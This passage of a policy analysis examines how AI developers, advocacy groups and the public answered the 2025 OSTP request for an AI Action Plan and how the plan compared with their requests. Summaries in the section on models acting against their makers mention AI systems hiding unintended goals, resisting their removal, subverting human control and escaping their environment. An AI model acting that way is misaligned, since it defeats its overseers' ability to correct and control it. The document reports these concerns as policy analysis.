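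Anthropic wanted the rule tightened. Buyers in the second tier could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence review, and these orders didn't count towards a country's cap. A smuggler could exploit this by placing several orders just below the limit. Anthropic asked for a lower limit but left the number to the officials who review chip exports. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.

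Separately from the rule, Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the existing limits. The H20 is weaker than the H100 for the initial training of a model but very good at generating text. Text generation matters for training because developers now improve models partly by having them produce huge numbers of answers and rewarding the good ones.

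OpenAI proposed keeping the three tiers but moving many more countries into the top one, reserving the second for countries that had let chips leak to China. It also wanted to abolish the caps on computing power for top-tier countries. Meyer contrasts this with Anthropic's position. The two companies did differ on third countries, but they were closer on China than the contrast suggests. Lehane wrote that controls could expand to chips for large-scale text generation and reinforcement learning, the same uses that worried Anthropic about the H20.

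Google, a large cloud provider, objected that the Diffusion Rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and argued that this could undermine the administration's economic goals. Microsoft, another large cloud provider, also wanted more countries in the top tier. But it asked for stronger enforcement of a requirement that the most advanced chips go only to data centres that the American government has certified as secure. Its reason, Meyer reports, was that Chinese companies could rent computing power from small operators in Asia and the Middle East that do little to check their customers. Microsoft was well placed to run certified data centres, so the requirement would also have brought it business. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, could support tighter limits at little direct cost, and those limits would have slowed its Chinese competitors.

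Meta's main export concern was that the administration might restrict the release of open model weights, and it spent most of its submission arguing against that, according to Platformer. The Diffusion Rule covered the weights of some advanced closed models but not published weights, so Meta was defending the existing policy. According to PYMNTS, it also asked federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, arguing that they were more secure and easier to adapt. Clegg (2024) had already announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Meta was offering its open model, Llama, to American security agencies.

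OpenAI said that the country needed both open and closed models, much as it had told NTIA a year earlier. Anthropic asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights" without specifying whether they should cover open releases. If they did, they would have hurt Meta's business more than any other American company's.

### The rest of the wish lists

The table compares the companies' requests. The Meta and Microsoft columns are based on accounts in Platformer, PYMNTS, Meyer and Axios, and on the Frontier Model Forum's response. A dash means that these sources, or the company's own submission, contain no request on the subject.

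| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | Voluntary, in return for legal protection | Build capacity now; compulsory if evidence shows critical risk | Voluntary; other countries accept home tests | Voluntary (through the forum) | Voluntary (through the forum) |
| Security of weights | Conditions for data centres abroad | NIST standards, clearances, purchasing rules | Joint research and security protocols | – | – |
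| Chip exports | More uncapped countries; tighter on China | Tighter on China and third countries | Lighter burden on cloud providers | – | More uncapped countries; stronger enforcement |
| Threat intelligence | Classified information for developers | Two-way channels | More sharing with industry | – | – |
| Duty to report incidents | – | – | – | – | – |
| Open-weight models | Support both open and closed | Test models that anyone releases online | – | No restrictions; agencies should use them | – |
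| State laws | Exempt participants from frontier-security laws | – | Displace laws on frontier models | Avoid a patchwork | – |
| Copyright | Protect fair use | – | Protect fair use and data mining | Executive order declaring training fair use | – |
| Liability | Protection for participants | – | No developer liability for users' misuse | – | – |
| Energy | Faster permits, new transmission law | 50 extra gigawatts by 2027 | Faster permits, grid reform | – | Faster permits, stronger grid |
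| Government purchasing | Faster security approval | AI in every suitable workflow | Systems that work across suppliers | Prefer open models | More AI in defence |

Google's liability request bears most directly on safety. The company argued that whoever controls a stage of an AI system's life should answer for that stage, and that a developer often can't see how customers use its model. This is reasonable when a hospital installs a chatbot badly, but less convincing when a model helps somebody make a pathogen, because the developer controls the model's training and safeguards. Google's rule that developers shouldn't "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users" would give them less financial reason to add safeguards. Anthropic had argued in 2023 that developers shouldn't be solely liable, but its 2025 submission didn't address liability, state laws or copyright.

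The requests about energy and purchasing would all have helped the companies' sales or lowered their costs, but the companies gave public reasons for them. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It warned that without enough domestic power, developers might have to train models or store weights abroad, where a foreign government could steal them. OpenAI complained that federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, against one to three in the private sector, with no clear gain in protection. Lehane suggested a faster route whose criteria could include having developed one of the top 20 models on a recognised ranking. OpenAI would easily have met that criterion, unlike a small software company that built its product on somebody else's model.

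OpenAI also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to prioritise transformers and gas turbines for data centres. Biden had used the same law to make frontier developers report their safety tests.

Platformer counted uses of the word "safety" and found one each in the OpenAI and Google submissions, none in Meta's, and only references to the AI Safety Institute in Anthropic's. OpenAI's submission actually contains the word three times, once in the institute's name and twice in a recommendation about representing American companies' interests abroad. Word counts are a poor measure of how much the submissions concerned safety, because companies that once wrote "safety" were now writing "national security".

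The responses differed in how much space they gave to safety and security. Anthropic gave about a quarter of its ten pages to testing and developers' security, and another page to chip controls. OpenAI gave under two of its fifteen pages to testing, standards, threat intelligence and secure data centres, and Google gave them a little over one of its twelve. Almost all of the Frontier Model Forum's short response is about safety and security.

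The companies clearly tailored their submissions to the new administration. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's order, but wrote of America's "global dominance" where Mintz gives the phrase as "global AI dominance". Platformer thought Anthropic was hiding its concern about AI risk in the language of national security. But Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum still asked the administration to build on national security memorandums about AI, and Anthropic named the one Biden had signed in October 2024.

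### The appeal to competition with China

Many of the requests, including several that had little to do with security, came with a version of the same argument:

1. The United States must stay ahead of China in AI.
2. Its lead is small, as DeepSeek's R1 model showed.
3. A particular policy holds back American developers more than Chinese ones, or the reverse.
4. The government should therefore drop that policy, or strengthen it.

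The first two steps can support almost any request, because only the third connects them to a particular policy. R1 was some evidence that a Chinese company could come close to the American frontier, but much weaker evidence about whether copyright licences, state laws or chip controls would decide who stayed ahead.

On copyright, Lehane argued that Chinese developers would use copyrighted works whatever the law said, and that if American companies lost the right to use them without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". That follows only if paying for licences or doing without the works would set American models back a long way, and OpenAI did not estimate either effect. Platformer called the idea that America would immediately lose "absurd". The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright at the time, so a government statement in favour of fair use could also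 have helped both companies a good deal in court.

The argument about state laws is a little stronger. OpenAI pointed to 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and said that states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The enforcement point is probably right, but the figure counts bills on every AI subject, most of which would never become law, and it doesn't measure the burden of the few that dealt with frontier models. A developer that already tested its models for dangerous capabilities might have needed little extra work to comply with a state law requiring such tests.

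On open models, the same Chinese release led three companies to three different requests:

- Meta argued that if Washington restricted American open models, developers around the world would build on DeepSeek's and absorb "authoritarian values" with them. It wanted no restrictions.
- Anthropic pointed to R1's willingness to answer questions about biological weapons. It wanted the government to be able to test any model released online, wherever it came from.
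- OpenAI warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to tamper with its models or hand over users' data. It wanted friendly countries to keep Chinese models that posed such risks out of their data centres.

A government could adopt all three requests, but each would also help the company that made it. Meta gave its models away and wanted others to build on them. Anthropic already ran the kind of tests it was recommending. OpenAI sold access to its models, and its request would remove a cheap competitor. Platformer also noticed a gap in Meta's argument, since open release makes American models available in China too. Researchers had already used Llama to build applications for the Chinese military.

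Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over chip exports because they had different fears about third countries. Anthropic worried that chips sold to these countries would end up in China, while OpenAI worried more that countries unable to buy enough American chips would turn to Huawei, China's main supplier, and to Chinese models. Both could happen at once, and which matters more depends on how many chips smugglers move and how many Huawei could supply instead. Neither company gave figures for either quantity, so an official reading both submissions would have had little basis for choosing between them.

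Google's argument relied much less on China. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" but named China only when asking for easier ways to challenge patents. It wrote that the number of US patents granted to China had grown by more than 30% in a year, and that foreign owners could use wrongly granted AI patents to block American companies. A review process that cancels weak patents also helps any large technology company that expects to be sued over them.

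Platformer observed that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before anyone had heard of it. Meta's record supports this. In its comment to NTIA in March 2024, ten months before R1, Meta (2024) had already argued that open release would make American technology the standard for the world's developers and spread American values. R1 therefore can't be the reason Meta wanted open models left alone. The request may still be a good one, and R1 did give Meta a concrete example of the foreign competitor it had been warning about.

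## Spring 2025: what safety advocates and the public asked for

The five developers and the Frontier Model Forum sent six of the 10,068 responses in OSTP's file. Private individuals sent more than nine in ten, and several hundred came from advocacy groups, think tanks, universities, trade associations and smaller companies. The advocates adapted to the new administration much as the developers had. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for safeguards on AI, grouped its 26 recommendations under the three aims in Trump's order: national security, human flourishing and economic competitiveness.

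### Who should check frontier models

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wanted outsiders to audit advanced models for national security dangers. It urged officials to "introduce" such audits in the executive summary of its *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025). In a press release the next day, *CAIP Calls for Mandatory National Security Audits* (2025), it asked for the audits to be compulsory. That request was stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic asked for in 2025.

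Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred that the government use its buying power. Any company with a state-of-the-art model and a federal contract would have to show that the model had robust safeguards against helping to make weapons of mass destruction. A President could impose this without Congress. A developer could avoid the requirement by giving up federal work, but OpenAI, Google and Meta were all trying to get more of it. The group suggested WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, as one possible test. It is a weak choice because it measures what a model knows, not whether its safeguards work.

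The most far-reaching proposal was in ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025). ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, wanted Congress to turn the AI Safety Institute into an independent regulator that could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. It would issue three kinds of licence:

- a training licence, for models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
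- a computing licence, for data centres faster than 10^17 operations a second
- an application licence, for anyone building a product on a licensed model

ControlAI's training threshold was a tenth of the one in Biden's order, which had only required reports, and its data centre threshold was a thousandth of the order's. A data centre running at that threshold, 10^17 operations a second, would need more than three years to train a model large enough to require the first licence, so the rule would have covered many operators who couldn't build a frontier model by themselves. ControlAI also wanted these operators to track their hardware and check their customers, which could help detect a training run spread over several sites.

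Advocates were as divided over licences as companies had been in 2023. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says it told OSTP that licensing schemes would entrench the biggest companies.

Eight CNAS researchers replied together, though CNAS itself takes no institutional positions. *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues, 2025) asked for more government expertise on frontier models and an "agile, pro-innovation approach to AI risk management", requests that most developers could have supported.

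A government testing centre had wide support. Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI, like Anthropic and OpenAI, wanted to keep the AI Safety Institute in some form, but the two advocacy groups disagreed about its role. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted it to advise the White House and examine foreign models such as DeepSeek's R1, while ControlAI wanted it to have the power to refuse a licence.

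### Models that act against their makers

The developers had concentrated on misuse by people. Several advocates were at least as worried about what a model might do by itself.

METR, a research non-profit that measures how well AI systems work without human help, stated the concern most precisely in its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025). It warned that AI systems could plausibly end up with goals that nobody intended, hide those goals and resist attempts to remove them. It asked for formal standards on how and when developers should measure AI systems' abilities. These included the familiar abilities to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, but also the abilities to work alone on long tasks, automate AI research and subvert human control. The second group went well beyond the developers' requests.

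METR was cautious about mandates, asking officials to "prepare and consider" requiring reports of large training runs, outside oversight of safety plans and stricter security if circumstances warranted it. Biden's reporting requirement had just been revoked, so a request to restore it immediately would probably have failed.

ControlAI wanted bans on AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, on systems that break out of their assigned environment, and on AI that improves other AI systems. Read literally, the last ban would have covered ordinary work at AI companies, where engineers were already using models to write code. ControlAI believed that AI able to match people at any intellectual task might be only two to four years away, based partly on public statements by the heads of the companies it wanted regulated.

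The Center for AI Policy warned that a total loss of control over AI could kill millions of people. Apart from the audits, its remedies were modest by comparison. It asked for more federal research into how models work and a requirement that frontier developers take part in emergency planning.

### Spies, chips and incidents

Think tanks and safety groups often made security requests close to Anthropic's. In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked NIST to write standards for protecting model weights that match the two highest levels on a scale from the RAND research organisation. Like Anthropic, the institute also wanted export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip. Chilukuri and colleagues asked for tighter chip controls and higher security requirements at AI companies, and the Center for AI Policy asked for more field agents to catch smugglers.

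Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted to keep the Diffusion Rule and strengthen it by letting countries import chips freely only if they required cloud companies to check their customers. It also proposed that intelligence agencies attempt realistic break-ins at the leading developers. Companies could refuse, but would then lose access to defence contracts and other sensitive work.

Like the developers, Chilukuri and colleagues wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, but they also wanted regular talks with Beijing about AI security. ControlAI hoped Trump would negotiate an international deal that bound China to American safety standards.

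Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a confidential, voluntary channel for reporting incidents. Like the developers, it didn't ask for mandatory reporting. It went further on whistleblowers, asking for protection for employees who reported dangerous activities even when those activities weren't clearly illegal, which could expose failures that a company kept quiet about. *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the youth-led group Encode wanted the government to designate frontier models as critical infrastructure, which would make them subject to existing rules on reporting cyber incidents. The Center for AI Policy made a similar request.

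### Civil rights and open models

The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) and two other groups wrote about software that screens tenants, scores borrowers and values homes. They asked for compulsory impact assessments at least once a year, independent audits, bias tests and enforcement against companies that failed to comply. They also wanted companies to search for versions of a program that were equally accurate but less discriminatory.

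The alliance and the Center for AI Policy both asked for mandatory audits, but the alliance wanted to test for discrimination and the center for dangers to national security. A model could pass the first test and fail the second, since one that treats every borrower fairly might still help somebody make a pathogen. The alliance also wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute and described its mission as including "clear regulatory standards", although the institute had never had the power to set them.

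The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked for less compulsion. In *CDT Comments on AI Action Plan* (2025), it supported NIST's voluntary standards, as many companies did, but wanted them to cover privacy and discrimination as well as weapons. Its firmest demands were about the government's own use of AI: agencies should test for bias, tell people when a high-risk system affected them, and let them appeal. It based much of this on orders Trump signed in his first term.

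The Center for Democracy & Technology sided with Meta on open models and gave the same warning about Chinese rivals. It argued that limiting exports of open weights would in effect ban their release, so any export restrictions should exempt open models. Anthropic's request included no such exemption. The center did accept that open models carried risks, and it wanted the government to monitor their capabilities in case restrictions became necessary.

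### The Harvard study

For *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely, then had a language model sort all 10,068 responses on the docket by worldview. The six groups were accelerationists, who want speed and little regulation; responsible-AI advocates, who stress fairness and accountability; open-AI innovators; safety advocates, who put catastrophic and long-term risks first; supporters of public-interest AI, who stress rights and inclusion; and national security hawks.

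| Group | Submissions read closely | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 16 | OpenAI, Meta and Amazon emphasised speed; Microsoft, IBM and Intel also stressed trust and voluntary standards |
| Smaller technology companies | 5 | Divided among voluntary standards, openness and cybersecurity |
| Venture capital | 4 | The strongest opposition to regulation |
| Industry associations | 6 | One voluntary national framework instead of differing state laws |
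| Companies outside technology | 3 | Responsible use, mostly through voluntary standards |
| Universities, advocacy groups and think tanks | 11 | Rights, bias audits and legal redress; universities also wanted closer work with industry |

The researchers mainly concluded that industry and civil society had different ideas of what AI policy is for. Companies disagreed about how much regulation they could accept, but generally wanted American leadership and light regulation. Civil society wanted accountability and a remedy for people harmed by AI. The researchers found advocacy for safety "largely absent" from industry, with Anthropic as the notable exception.

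To classify the full docket, the researchers first compared OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed about 99% of the time on the type of institution and about 85% on worldview. The researchers chose Gemini because it was much cheaper, and instructed it to give each comment a primary and a secondary worldview. Gemini discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. After a few corrections by hand, 16 comments remained from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (which included venture capital) and 9,318 from civil society.

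The 99% agreement on commenter type was easy to reach, because the prompt listed the 16 Big Tech companies by name and 97% of the remaining comments came from civil society. Two models that answered "civil society" for all of those would have agreed perfectly. The 85% agreement on worldview matters more. If the models disagreed on 15% of the whole docket, they would have assigned different worldviews to more than 1,400 comments, over five times the number from all technology companies together. The researchers then revised the prompt to reduce errors, but they do not report an agreement rate for the revised version. Because two models can agree by making the same mistake, the labels also need to be compared with those of human readers, and the researchers do not report how often they matched.

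The definitions also determined part of the result. The prompt instructed the model to label a comment "National Security Hawk" if it stressed American leadership in international competition. Commenters could get that label just for repeating the aim of OSTP's notice, American dominance in AI. So could a company that described tests for biological weapons as national security work, although a broader definition of safety would include those tests.

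That weakens the finding about Anthropic. Google, OpenAI and the Frontier Model Forum had all supported government tests for such dangers, so industry did address safety in that sense. The finding is stronger if safety means binding requirements or protection from a model's own behaviour. But Carvão and colleagues overstate Anthropic's position when they describe it as "advocating for mandatory model evaluations", because the sentence they quote from Anthropic makes any requirement depend on evidence of critical risk. They also count Intel as a safety advocate, largely because it recommended security features in hardware.

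"Civil society" is an even stranger category, because the prompt put individuals, universities, governments, large companies outside technology and every trade association into it. Under those rules the Frontier Model Forum, whose members were all big technology companies, belonged to civil society. The close reading treats industry associations separately. However, it concludes that civil society groups reject national security as the main way to think about AI policy, even though one of the 11 in its sample, the Center for AI Policy, made national security audits its first request.

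### Counting recommendations

Five days after OSTP released the file, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a science and technology policy think tank, published a searchable database of requests that an AI system had extracted from it. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) counts 9,313 submissions from individuals, about 93% of the total. Around 95% of those were about AI and copyright, and many dealt with the effects on artists. Most of the people who wrote in were objecting to something, though the White House presented the "huge volume" of comments as a sign of Americans' "deep interest" in AI.

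IFP's figures also show that individuals dominate Harvard's civil society group. They would make up about 95% of it even if every comment the Harvard team discarded came from an individual. The group's overall results therefore mostly reflect people worried about copyright, with little influence from its few hundred organisations.

The two teams disagreed about which comments had substance. IFP judged more than 8,300 of the individual submissions (over 90%) to be very short, negative and "non-substantive", while Carvão and colleagues discarded only 485 of all the comments. A short comment can still make a clear policy request, such as "stop companies from training on my drawings without permission".

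IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations from 721 submissions by organisations. It tagged 1,129 as about infrastructure, 721 as about security, 605 as about evidence of risks, 194 as about export controls and 156 as about open-source AI. Most of the export-control recommendations were for stronger or more effective controls, so Anthropic's position was closer to the majority than Google's. Frontier developers concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and IFP found that they avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

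The tags overlap. Recommendations for a well-funded government institute with AI experts appear under both security and evidence of risks, so a developer that asked for government testing might have seemed to avoid one subject because the software filed its request under the other. Counting recommendations also gives more weight to organisations with long lists. The average organisation made between six and seven recommendations. If the software picked up all 26 from Americans for Responsible Innovation, that group counted about four times as much as the average, and a proposal to audit every frontier model counted the same as one for a new training course.

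IFP also had a stake in the subject. Its own response to OSTP (IFP, 2025) asked for faster data-centre construction, tests focused on national security and better export controls, among other things. That stake is no reason to doubt the counts, but IFP's overview describes only topics that overlap with its interests and leaves out two of the three most popular, "standards & regulation" and "data & IP".

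### What the numbers can't measure

Stephanie Forbes and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, compared 755 comments from organisations with the Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. They found that the plan included three common requests: training for workers and students, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry. It omitted three others: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses. The plan also prioritised fighting "woke AI", which only a few organisations had emphasised.

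Forbes and Zweifel-Keegan don't count how often any of these themes came up or explain how they identified them, so it's unclear whether "many" means 80 organisations or 400. Their comparison helps identify requests that the White House left out, but it is less useful for explaining why the White House included others. For example, Biden's order had also supported worker training, so officials hardly needed to get that idea from the docket.

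Some commenters expected a reasoned reply, but the law doesn't require one after a request for information, however many people make the same point. The Center for AI and Digital Policy had told readers of its guide for commenters, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, that they were entitled to a "reasoned response".

The number of comments on copyright counted for little. Roughly 8,800 individuals wrote about the issue, but the plan doesn't mention it. In his speech announcing the plan, Trump argued that copyright enforcement shouldn't go so far that it held back innovation. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had asked for much the same. They may have persuaded him, but he had already ordered officials to remove barriers to AI development, so he had his own reasons to agree.

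## July 2025 to March 2026: the Action Plan and the dispute over state laws

The Trump White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It lists recommended actions for federal agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, signed it with David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, and Marco Rubio, the acting National Security Advisor. The plan had no legal force, as IAPP explained, but Trump issued three executive orders alongside it that agencies had to follow. They covered "woke AI" in government, permits for data centres and exports of American AI.

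The plan credits no respondent with any of its ideas, so an outsider can only compare the texts. The table compares ten requests with the plan. "Adopted" means that the plan recommends roughly what the respondents wanted, not that an agency later carried out the recommendation or that the respondents were the reason for it.

| Request | Who wanted it | Words in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
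| Government tests of frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Frontier Model Forum, several advocacy groups | "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Adopted, without compulsion |
| Better protection of model weights | Anthropic, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers" | Partly adopted |
| Stronger enforcement of chip controls | Anthropic, Microsoft, CNAS researchers, Center for AI Policy | "location verification features" | Adopted, but policy on the H20 chip contradicted Anthropic's request |
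| Protection against AI-assisted biological weapons | Anthropic, the Frontier Model Forum, METR | "robust nucleic acid sequence screening" | Adopted, with an extra duty on laboratories |
| Research into how models work | Center for AI Policy, other research groups | "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | Adopted |
| Reporting of and response to AI incidents | Several think tanks, Center for AI Policy, Encode | "encourage the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information" | Partly adopted |
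| Freedom to release open weights | Meta, Center for Democracy & Technology | "fundamentally up to the developer" | Adopted |
| Federal displacement of state frontier laws | OpenAI, Google | "not interfere with states' rights to pass prudent laws" | Partly adopted, through pressure on funding |
| A federal position on copyright | OpenAI, Google and Meta for fair use; thousands of individuals against | None | Absent |
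| More power for data centres | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction" | Adopted, without a numerical target |

The plan gave safety advocates more than OSTP's notice had suggested it would, but most of what they got was research, guidance and testing that no developer had to take part in.

### Tests, stolen models and biology

Under the plan, CAISI and developers would together test frontier models for much the same cyber and weapons dangers the companies had named in March. Officials reasoned that because American models led the world, their dangers were "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries would soon have. The plan also gave priority to hiring AI researchers, which would help build the expert team Anthropic had requested. But it did not require developers to submit their models, and it set no consequence for models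 that did badly. It also left out the legal protection OpenAI had wanted in return for taking part.

The closest match in wording is about foreign models. In March, Lehane had proposed on OpenAI's behalf that the government compare American AI with that of adversaries and check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". The plan told CAISI to make the same comparison and to look for "malign foreign influence" and "backdoors". The officials who wrote the plan probably took this wording from the Commerce Department rather than directly from OpenAI, since the department had used nearly the same words in June, in its statement renaming the AI Safety Institute. Someone at Commerce may have taken the idea from OpenAI in the spring, but Americans for Responsible Innovation had also asked for checks on foreign models, and "malign influence" is a stock phrase in national security documents.

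Anthropic had less success on model theft. It had wanted NIST to write security standards for the computers that train and run AI. The White House proposed new standards for high-security data centres, but in a passage about centres for the military and intelligence agencies. It offered to work with private developers against hackers and insider threats, but proposed no standard for them to meet. The new standards might not cover developers' own machines, which are probably where a thief would go to steal the best American model.

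The plan also partly matched Anthropic's request on intelligence sharing. Anthropic had named the existing information-sharing centres for critical infrastructure as a model for how developers and spy agencies could exchange intelligence. The plan would create a centre for AI, run by the Department of Homeland Security, but its purpose would be to warn infrastructure operators about threats to AI security.

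Several think tanks had asked for a national database of AI failures. The plan instead called for agencies to add AI to their existing cyber incident playbooks and encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities. These steps could help an agency respond to a hacked chatbot, but they wouldn't reveal a near miss inside an AI lab unless the developer chose to report it.

The plan's research proposals came closer to addressing the advocates' fear that a model might act against its makers. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, would lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), AI control (keeping a model safe even if it tries to misbehave) and resistance to attack. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* noted that agencies would also run a "hackathon" to find weaknesses in AI systems. The officials gave a military reason, writing that unpredictable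 models are hard to use where lives are at stake. IFP had found that proposals to spend defence research money on making models more robust and explainable were among the themes of the March responses, so the idea had support well beyond the groups that worried about loss of control.

The plan's firmest safety requirement was about biology. Every institution with federal research funding would have to order DNA from suppliers that compare each request with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. Officials wanted this enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". The developers' March requests had concentrated on testing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The White House also wanted to act at a later stage, when that person orders the DNA. The requirement would apply to laboratories and, through them, to their suppliers, but would give AI developers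 no new duty.

### Chips, power and open models

The plan suggested using location features in advanced chips to check that they hadn't ended up in hostile countries. Commerce would also work with intelligence agencies to find smuggling routes. Better enforcement had been a common request. New controls on parts for chip-making machines roughly matched a suggestion in OpenAI's submission. The plan did not include the larger export enforcement budget that Anthropic had asked for.

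The administration's decisions on particular chips didn't always fit its plan. It had restricted Nvidia's H20 in April, as Anthropic wanted, but reversed that decision in July, shortly before the plan came out. Anthropic objected, quoting the plan's statement that denying adversaries advanced computing was a matter of national security. Its technical argument was about memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of memory. Bandwidth limits how fast a model can generate text, and newer models do better when they generate more text before answering. Huawei had chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth.

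Supporters could reply that the sales kept Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but Anthropic thought China would pursue self-sufficiency either way. The plan's position on enforcement doesn't settle this disagreement, because better enforcement only helps block chips that officials have decided to restrict.

The argument over the Diffusion Rule had already ended in May 2025, when the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. This suited Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both wanted to keep the rule in some form.

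The developers got most of what they asked for on energy. OpenAI had asked for "categorical exclusions", which let projects of a given type skip a detailed environmental review, and Anthropic had suggested putting power plants and data centres on federal property. The plan recommended both. But Trump had declared an energy emergency on 20 January, before OSTP invited comments, and the plan lists that declaration among the steps he had already taken. The submissions may have helped officials choose particular measures, but they can't be the reason the administration wanted to build.

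The plan was also good for AI developers' sales to the government. Anthropic had proposed adding AI to every suitable federal workflow. Officials wanted agencies, as far as practicable, to give frontier language models to all employees whose work could benefit.

Meta got its main request, that Washington not restrict open models, though this was already the policy. The plan also praised open models' "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, which was much the same argument Meta had made. Meta had also wanted agencies to be told to prefer open models. The plan instead proposed a purchasing system that would let agencies choose easily among several models, which was closer to Google's request.

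### What the plan left out

None of the plan's recommendations would have made a developer do any of the following:

- submit a model to an outside audit or obtain a licence
- publish the results of its safety tests
- report a serious incident
- protect employees who warned of dangers

The plan's list of national security risks also left out the abilities that METR most wanted developers to measure, such as automating AI research and subverting human control. CNAS researchers had recommended regular talks with Beijing about AI security, but the plan's diplomacy section was about countering Chinese influence in international bodies and persuading allies to copy American export controls.

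Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested using federal contracts to secure safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The White House accepted the method but used it to seek political neutrality instead of those safeguards. It said agencies should contract only with frontier developers whose systems were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias".

Civil-rights groups had asked for NIST's standards to cover discrimination as well as security, but the plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also called for a review of investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had begun under Biden, to make sure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation".

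### How developers and advocates reacted

Businesses were mostly pleased with the plan. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called it "quite strong" in a statement archived by The American Presidency Project. Anthropic praised its infrastructure measures, its research programme and its support for CAISI.

Anthropic also listed recommendations in the plan that it considered closely aligned with its own, but the list slightly overstates the overlap. It includes the plan's call for a public consultation on regulations that hinder AI, which covers rules that apply to private companies. Anthropic's request in March was much narrower. It had asked officials to find and remove barriers to using AI "at the federal agencies".

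Anthropic's main regret was that the plan did so little about transparency. It wanted leading developers to be legally required to report publicly on their safety tests and their models' capabilities. This was a firmer position than in its March submission, which had asked the administration only to "encourage" disclosure. The lack of a legal requirement in the plan therefore probably shouldn't be read as the White House rejecting a request from Anthropic.

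Several safety and policy groups responded more warmly to the Action Plan than their March submissions might suggest. LawAI, an institute that studies AI law, welcomed the plan's work on interpretability and its focus on standards and evaluation. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was glad to see the DARPA programme but wanted it to cover neglected problems such as interactions among several AI systems. The Federation of American Scientists said the plan included proposals that echoed its own.

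In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, the group's president, Brad Carson, described the plan as "increasing oversight of AI systems while maintaining a hands-off approach" to firm rules. He saw an opportunity to learn more about the risks of frontier models, but was concerned that the plan also targeted state safeguards.

### The autumn request about federal rules

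On 26 September 2025 OSTP began the consultation promised in the plan. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked which federal laws, rules and procedures "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI, gave people a month to answer, and said OSTP would not respond to individual submissions.

Officials wrote in the notice that the benefits of AI could not come through "complete de-regulation" and that public trust needed suitable rules. They were mainly looking for rules that assume a human is doing the work. For example, a vehicle safety standard may assume a human driver, and medical device approval may assume that the product won't change afterward, although an AI diagnostic tool may keep changing.

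They sorted barriers into five kinds:

1. Rules that don't fit AI but that an agency could apply flexibly, perhaps with a waiver or a pilot scheme.
2. Rules that can't accommodate AI at all without a change in the law, for example because a statute requires a human decision-maker.
3. Rules that may or may not apply to AI, where guidance would help.
4. Rules aimed directly at AI, such as a ban on federal employees using it on their work computers.
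5. Problems inside organisations, such as a lack of trained staff.

None of the six questions concerned state laws, but OpenAI raised them in its reply of 27 October. Lehane (2025) again proposed protecting companies that partnered with CAISI from state laws on frontier models. The March version had covered laws on frontier-model "security", and the new one covered "security and safety". As in March, Lehane set no minimum requirements for taking part. Lehane also argued that federal rules "should not outpace consensus-based standards", which were still at an early stage. Together, the two requests would have left a gap, because state rules would have stopped applying to CAISI's partners at once, while federal rules would not have come until the standards were ready, which might take years.

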